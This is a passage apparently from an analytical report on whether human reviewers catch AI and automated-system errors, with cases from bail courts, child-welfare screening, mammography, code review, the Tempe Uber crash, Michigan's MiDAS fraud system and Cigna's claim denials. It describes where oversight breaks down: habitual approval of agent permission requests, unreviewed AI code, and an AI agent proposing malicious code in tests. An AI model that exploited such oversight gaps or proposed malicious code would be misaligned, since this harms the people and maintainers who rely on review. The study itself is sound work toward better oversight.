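where $b$ is the chance that the AI errs on a case and $t$ is the chance that the reviewer misses that error. The last term is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are easy and half are hard.

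| Claims | AI errors | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 500 hard | 90 | 60% | 54 |
| **All 1,000** | **100** | **56%** | **56** |

If the agency spreads its seeds evenly over easy and hard claims, the reviewer misses 40% of the seeded errors. The same reviewer misses 56% of the AI's real errors, because nine out of ten of those are in hard claims. Ghanem proposes reporting the ratio of the real miss rate to the seeded one, which is 1.4 here. A ratio of 1 means the seeds accurately measure how often the reviewer misses real errors, and a higher ratio means they underestimate it. The agency can lower the ratio by seeding copies of the AI's past errors in the proportions in which they occur.

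To calculate the ratio, the agency needs to know which real errors its reviewers missed, so seeds can't replace audits. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record any defects found later, along with their severity, how long they took to find and what kind of review the work had passed. A benefits agency could keep the same record for claims its caseworkers approved. Real errors accumulate slowly, so early estimates of the ratio would be imprecise. If caseworkers missed 12 of 24 real errors and 15 of 60 seeds, the ratio would be 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.6.

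## Records and field trials of deployed systems

An agency that wants to know how well review works in practice can start with its own records. The override rate is the easiest figure to get from them, but a low rate can mean that the AI is good or that reviewers aren't paying attention.

### What an override rate can't show

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 claims and override 50 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
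|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 50 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 |
| Right decisions overridden | 10 | 10 |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **5%** |
| **Override precision** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Right after review | 98% | 83% |

Office B has a poor AI and reviewers who miss four errors out of five, but its override log looks the same as Office A's. Rechecking the overrides wouldn't distinguish the two offices either, because the same share of overrides was correct in both.

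High override rates are just as ambiguous. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription looks unsafe, and doctors can override the warning. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The hospital would need to fix the allergy warnings, which were mostly unnecessary, and find out why doctors were ignoring the kidney warnings. These alerts came from fixed rules, not a trained model, but an override log for an AI system also doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

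Asking experts to judge overrides is slow, and the experts may disagree. Researchers would rather score overrides by what happened afterwards, but an override often changes which outcomes they can observe.

### Bail judges and an algorithm

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant goes free before trial. The main risk of release is misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. This is another case of partial verification, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so mistaken detentions can't be identified.

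Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. The study relied on the judges' rotating shifts, which meant that among people arrested at about the same time and place, whether a defendant got a strict or lenient judge was close to chance.

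An invented example shows why this helps. Among defendants with low risk scores, one judge releases 80%, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. Since both judges see similar defendants, the trend suggests that a judge who released everyone in this group would see a rate of about 14%. An algorithm that released exactly this group would have the same rate. If the group makes up 83% of all defendants, the fair comparison is with a judge who also releases 83% of all defendants. If 16% of the people that judge releases commit misconduct, the judge's choices led to a rate two percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

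Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates overrides due to leniency from overrides due to a different ranking of defendants. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but agrees with its ranking will do exactly as well as the algorithm, so only judges who rank defendants differently can do better or worse.

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15% over the mean. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

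The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used, so override rates would not have identified them. Years of experience would not have either, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the other judges' release rates also fell after they heard an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, while the better judges' rates did not.

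The method assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. Under the law in this city, that should be their only aim, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates or only new crimes. The assumption would be much less plausible for sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the top 10%, so the court couldn't simply use them to decide who may override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence on how the better judges differ from the rest suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

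These judges also had little opportunity to get information that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything.

### Giving the advice at random

Researchers can also randomize who sees the AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. A risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge received it only in randomly selected cases.

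Random provision makes it possible to compare the number of mistakes in the two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and let $N$ be the number of people in a group who would behave if released. $N$ is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because the groups were formed at random.

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
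| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 145 |
| Released and behaved | 600 | 615 |
| Given cash bail, but would have behaved | $N - 600$ | $N - 615$ |
| **Mistakes** | **$N - 450$** | **$N - 470$** |

The advice prevented 20 mistakes in this invented example, whatever $N$ is. The calculation requires that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their risk scores and this changed their behavior.

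In the real trial, which had 1,891 cases in the published interim data, the advice changed decisions only slightly.

| | Judge didn't see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool was harsher | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In a log of the second group alone, the override rate would be 24.5% and the acceptance rate 75.5%. But the judge would have agreed with the tool about 70% of the time without seeing its advice, so the advice added only 5.6 percentage points.

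Seeing the advice did not detectably improve the judge's accuracy, and following the tool in every case would probably have reduced it. Ben-Michael and colleagues couldn't measure this exactly, because nobody knows what would have happened where the judge required bail and the tool recommended release. They calculated the best and worst possible results instead. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the tool did worse than the judge even at its best. They also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse too.

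Judges' overrides did harm in one place and following every recommendation would have done harm in another, but these results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, and Ben-Michael and colleagues counted needless bail as a mistake. A tool can rank people well but still give bad recommendations if its cut-off is too strict. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also suggested that the recommendations were harsher than necessary. An agency whose reviewers keep overriding an AI in the same direction should therefore check the cut-off before blaming the reviewers or the model.

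Advice can also change decisions without giving a judge any new information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. She argues that a recommendation protects judges, who face milder consequences for a mistake when they can point to the algorithm. The same motive could lead a caseworker to accept an AI's doubtful refusal, and training in spotting AI errors wouldn't remove that motive.

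Shops provide a more direct test, because a retailer can measure profit whether or not staff override. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a software tool's advice about which products to stock. Overrides reduced profit by nearly 6% on average but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because past sales are a poor guide to such products and merchants' knowledge of the market is more useful. Retailers therefore shouldn't ban all overrides just because they reduce profit on average.

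A study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which Angelova and colleagues cite, found that managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. A firm could reasonably limit their overrides, but it should first check whether some kinds of job are exceptions.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare chance to see what reviewers do when a live system suddenly breaks, which none of the studies above shows. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, an investigation was "mandatory", though a supervisor could still approve not investigating.

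The county later discovered a fault that made database queries return zeros where a family had a record, so the tool gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the staff had seen. They left out cases where the law required an investigation, since staff had no choice in those.

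The staff certainly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among reports that should have counted as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But they did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When investigation should have been mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. These choices fitted what investigators found. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case or offered services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, but in only 15% of the others.

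The staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it marked by mistake. This may be partly because they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland sentencing that found roughly the opposite: judges discounted recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to accept ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

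The recalculated score is only a prediction, so the study can't show how often staff were right about a child. Staff partly made up for a fault in the tool, but the study doesn't show that they predicted risk better than a working tool would have. Many of the miscalculated scores were also close to the recalculated ones.

### Why the screeners caught errors

Participants in laboratory experiments often accept wrong advice, including doctors who judged heart sounds, breast images and fictional patient cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons why the hotline staff did better. They drew these partly from conversations with the county and couldn't test them separately.

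The most important factor is probably that the staff had independent information. They heard the call and could open the county's records. When the tool read a family's history as zero, the correct history was still on file. In the heart-sound experiment, participants had only the recording and the AI's answer. Most of the bail judges were in a similar position, since they worked mainly from a short report. The judges could override and often did, so authority alone doesn't make overrides accurate.

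The staff also knew how to do the job without the tool, since those who had worked there before it arrived in August 2016 had been making these decisions from the call and the records. They may not have noticed that a score was wrong, and may simply have formed their own view and given the score limited weight. If so, people hired after the tool arrived may catch fewer errors, which De-Arteaga and colleagues raise as an open question.

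Staff's authority to override still mattered. They could decide most reports either way on their own, but for mandatory ones they had to ask a supervisor, which made an override harder but still possible.

The kind of error probably also helped reviewers notice it. A low score for a family with a long record of earlier investigations looks implausible to anyone who has the record open. Most wrong predictions are less obvious. If an AI gives a 10% risk to a family with an unremarkable history and the child later comes to harm, the file may have contained nothing to contradict the score. The hotline results are therefore good evidence that reviewers can catch faults in a tool's data, but weaker evidence that they can catch its ordinary mistakes.

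The tool displayed a number without an explanation or a list of the data behind it. A list might have exposed the fault by showing staff the false zeros. But it might also have looked complete enough that nobody opened the original records. A benefits agency could avoid this problem by showing the AI's inputs next to a link to the claimant's documents, and checking whether caseworkers open them.

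### Rules for reading mammograms

Reviewers in breast screening have less discretion. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and the second sees the first one's assessment. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to a procedure in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists would read the images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set out the rules in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

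| AI risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | What else the rules say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | About 70% | One | No marks on the image |
| 8 or 9 | About 20% | One | AI marks suspicious areas |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | AI marks suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% (within score 10) | About 1% | Two | Recall the woman unless the alarm is obviously false |

Radiologists read each image first without the AI's marks and then with them, although they could see the risk score from the start. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Readers could send difficult findings to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. When a risk score was in the highest 1%, the radiologist needed a clear reason not to act on the AI's warning, rather than the usual reason to act on it.

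The score determines which images get a second reader. Earlier studies of the same AI version found that 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening were in the group with a score of 10, the top tenth. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and 88% of them are in the top tenth, that group has about 53 cancers per 1,000 women and the rest have fewer than 1 per 1,000. A second reading is therefore far more useful in the top tenth. However, a lone radiologist who reads hundreds of low-score images without finding anything may miss the few cancers there.

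To detect such misses, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women. The detection figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

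| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI procedure also reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to test whether the AI procedure was acceptable, defined in advance as no more than 20% extra interval cancers, and the procedure met that limit.

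Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women. In the interim results from about 80,000 women, 60 cancers in the AI group and 38 in the standard group had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. A reduction in interval cancers would be better evidence of benefit, but the trial didn't establish one.

MASAI tested all its rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The radiologists were also nearly all experienced, and all the reading took place at one Swedish unit. Other programmes have used different rules with fairly similar results. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist working with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The trial also tested AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's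 result, and any image with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, with almost no change in recalls. The study observed ordinary practice and did not assign women at random, so it is weaker evidence of cause than MASAI, but it suggests that the benefit isn't limited to one Swedish unit.

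### More code than people can review

In software, AI has been adding to the work per reviewer, whereas breast screening reduced it by design. Developers propose changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

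By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their earlier level, and the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
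| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The amount of careful review increased even though the percentages fell, because the volume of pull requests tripled. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these results are ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate, because a team that looks less closely at its code may also find fewer faults to undo. Counting reversals also misses security holes and code that is hard to maintain.

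The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat as well. The proposals could have been worse, reviewers could have been stricter, or developers could have abandoned AI drafts more readily because they take little effort to produce. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other firms may see smaller changes.

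Review is less uniform in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of those without traces of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. A project's average review rate can therefore be high even when one developer's AI-written code is merged with almost no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review, and that people who didn't own the code had theirs approved faster than core members did. Projects would want the opposite, because newcomers know the code least well.

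AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, ask for permission more often than most people can carefully consider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That may be too low if nearly all the requests are harmless, but users who approve out of habit will also let the few harmful ones through. A company can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users are judging the requests, so it would need to plant some clearly unsafe ones or recheck a sample of approvals.

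Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the whole task, so fewer approvals alone don't mean that they stopped paying attention. It is unknown whether they interrupted at the right moments.

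### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The hotline staff could rely on skills they had learned before the tool existed. If routine use of AI weakens those skills, review could get worse over time even when the AI, the rules and the staff stay the same.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done before AI was introduced and 22.4% of those done after.

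A drop of six percentage points would be serious if lost skill caused it. But this observational before-and-after comparison did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so other differences could explain the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Clinics might also have used AI for the patients most likely to have growths, leaving the others for ordinary colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on AI in bowel screening, also advises caution about the finding.

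*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
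|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did detectably worse after losing it than before getting it. The inexperienced group had an apparent gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the three doctors in that group who had found polyps least often before AI did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The gain nearly vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, so there was no clear sign of learning.

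This is better evidence than the 2025 study, but it is not conclusive. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that never used AI. Those three doctors did too few colonoscopies in the last phase to show whether their skill had changed. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Most had done at most a few hundred colonoscopies with AI, and skills may take longer than that to fade. The two studies also used different measures. One counted polyps and the other counted adenomas, and many polyps are not adenomas.

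An agency can check whether its caseworkers' unaided accuracy is falling before this dispute is settled. Each month, it can have them decide a random sample of claims without AI and have a panel score their answers. This also gives caseworkers regular practice and provides the reviewer error rate needed to set the referral threshold.

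## Investigations of cases where human review failed or held

An incident investigation starts from a known failure and works backwards. Investigators can sometimes establish, to a fraction of a second, what the system did and what the reviewer could see, and they can sometimes explain why nobody stepped in. An override log or a field trial shows far less about any one case. But investigators can't tell how common such failures are, because hardly anyone investigates cases where the reviewer caught the error in time. They also know the outcome from the start, so a missed sign may look more obvious to them than it was at the time.

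### What the car detected in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a clear case of a person failing to override a system under test. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

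| Seconds before impact | System's classification of the woman | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
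| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The system detected her in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

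Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake hard for a hazard that didn't exist. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alert told her the pause had begun. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash within its braking limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In effect, the system left its hardest case to the operator but didn't alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

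An earlier warning was technically possible. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and, even if the driver did nothing, avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent British test centre got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course.

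### What the operator was doing

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

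The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The estimate allows for the possibility that even a careful driver might not have seen her straight away, because the car was coming out of a bend when the system first detected her. Video from the car makes the task look harder than it was, because the woman appears only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests.

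The board attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, which means not monitoring a machine closely enough and is related to automation bias. It ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. Uber's training had lasted three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, some of which simulated people crossing away from a crosswalk. After training, she had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The board also noted that rare failures are easier to miss, so those 73 trips may have made her worse at monitoring.

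In emergencies of this kind, Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. That probably reduced unnecessary takeovers, but it left the operator very little time when a takeover was necessary.

### One operator instead of two

When this operator began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. Uber said a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person to handle, and the change let it put more cars on the road. The tablet did simplify the notes, but a lone operator now had to look away from the road to make them. The car also no longer carried a second person who might have noticed a hazard or objected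 to the operator's phone use.

Uber had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number may have been much higher, since supervisors hardly checked anyone else. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. A few months earlier, she had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but none of those criteria measured whether she watched the road.

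The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing causes at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Dismissing the operator would not have fixed any of these three. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car and removed the one-second pause. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

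### When test operators take over now

In the same month that the board adopted its findings, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that develops safety practices, published *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). It recommends that test operators have at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the previous three years. It also recommends that interviewers look for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail.

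Operators then learn to drive the car manually before they supervise the automated system. In fault-injection training, instructors create situations that the system can't handle, or run it in a degraded state, so that operators learn what a failure looks like. This resembles seeding errors in a reviewer's queue, except that it must take place on a closed course or in a simulator. Before each trip, operators also hear about the system's known limits and any recent changes to it, so that they can watch for bicycles, for example, if the new software handles bicycles poorly.

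Operators should take control before a situation becomes unsafe, which is close to the opposite of Uber's rule. The reason is that a collision is far worse than an unnecessary takeover. If it is 1,000 times as bad, an operator should take over whenever the chance of a collision is above about 0.1%. Nearly all of those takeovers will prove unnecessary, so low override precision is not evidence of a bad operator here.

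The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also recommends two-person crews in early testing, a 15-minute break every two hours as a starting point, and a system that monitors the operator's attention. If that system can't warn the operator in real time, someone should periodically review the recordings. After each trip, the crew should document every unplanned takeover and what followed.

The main engineering guidance on the subject is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. The current edition, published in December 2020, incorporates material from the consortium's advice. It also recommends pairing new testers with experienced ones and reporting unexpected behaviour accurately, so that engineers can trace its cause. It covers only operators inside the car because too little was then known about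 remote test drivers to give even preliminary advice.

Operators can now also get a credential. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July, sets out a procedure for certified examiners to test an operator's skills. This should help employers compare applicants, but the Tempe operator had passed her tests too. An examination shows whether operators can take over when they are paying attention, but it is weak evidence of whether they will still be paying attention after dozens of uneventful trips.

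### Replaying a takeover

After an operator takes over from a self-driving car, developers use simulation to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. They start from the recorded situation, let the driving software continue as if the operator had done nothing, and model how everyone else on the road would have moved. If the simulated car touches something, the takeover probably prevented a real contact.

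*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* describes such an analysis of Waymo's automated cars. It counts 47 contacts, including 18 that happened and 29 that occurred only in the simulations. None would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user.

Replay can estimate which overrides were right, which a benefits agency's override log does not show. Dividing the 29 simulated contacts by the total number of takeovers would give a kind of override precision. The simulated contacts are 62% of all 47 contacts, but that share should not be read as a catch rate, because operators may have had no way to prevent some of the 18 real contacts. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its system driving before the Tempe crash, 25 involved another vehicle hitting the test car from behind.

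Replays are weakest at predicting what other people would have done if the car had kept going, since they might have braked or stepped back. Volvo's 20 versions of the woman's path were one way to deal with this, because a result that holds across many plausible movements is more reliable than one based on a single guess. Developers also run most replays on their own systems. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash found that its updated software would have braked more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided the woman, but by then Uber had had months to fix the faults the crash exposed.

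Takeovers can also cause harm. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A replay could help show whether steering away prevented a worse crash.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer decide many fraud cases with no reviewer, whereas in Tempe a reviewer was present but not watching. The agency's system, MiDAS, judged whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that MiDAS wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, many of whom had to repay money. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

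Associated Press (2017) reported that a review of fraud cases decided by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's computer had found an error rate of 93%. The agency stopped making such decisions automatically in August 2015. It then rechecked about 28,000 other cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. It had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

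| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud findings that were wrong | 93% | 47.5% (interim count) |

The two groups of cases probably differed from the start, so the figures don't show that staff involvement halved the error rate. Suppose that 930 of every 1,000 cases that reached staff were wrong, as in the computer-only group, and that staff let all 70 correct findings stand. For 47.5% of the remaining findings to be wrong, staff would have had to catch all but about 63 of the 930 errors, or 93% of them. Clinicians and crowd workers in experiments rarely come close to that. More likely, staff handled cases where fraud was more plausible to begin with. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single phone call.

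Nearly half of the fraud findings were wrong, even with staff involved. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaged over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. Staff who saw only the average would probably have made the same mistake as the computer.

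The accused person often had the missing information, such as the date a job ended, but an appeal is a poor substitute for review if the person appealing doesn't know what the accusation is based on. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency had to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). MiDAS stayed in use for years. Dale (2023), then the agency's director, told the state auditor that work had begun the previous year on a $78 million replacement.

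### Insurance denials at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, allegedly approved software's decisions without reading the cases. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. At that rate, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

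Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool and not AI, that it speeds up payment, and that nobody is denied care because the check takes place after treatment. The first point has some merit, since a doctor has little to add if the only question is whether two codes match. But a patient's file might explain an unusual test, and a doctor can't learn that without opening it.

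Patients sued in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

### Information, time, competence, authority and incentive

Human review has also worked. In UK AI Security Institute tests in July 2026, a human maintainer, the person who decides which code goes into a program, rejected malicious code that an AI agent had proposed. In Allegheny County, child-welfare hotline staff partly made up for a faulty risk score. Their case is better documented and allows a closer comparison with the failures.

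| | Tempe operator | Michigan staff | Cigna doctors (as alleged) | Hotline staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Clear view of the road, but no useful warning | Often averaged wages | Patient files left unopened | The call and the county's records |
| **Time** | 2 to 4 seconds | Unclear | 1.2 seconds on average | Enough to consult records |
| **Competence** | Trained and tested | Unclear | Qualified doctors | Many had done the job without the tool |
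| **Authority** | Could take over at any moment | None in automatic cases | Could refuse to sign | Needed a supervisor for some overrides |
| **Incentive** | Little chance of being caught looking away | Unclear | Fast denials saved the insurer money | Unclear |

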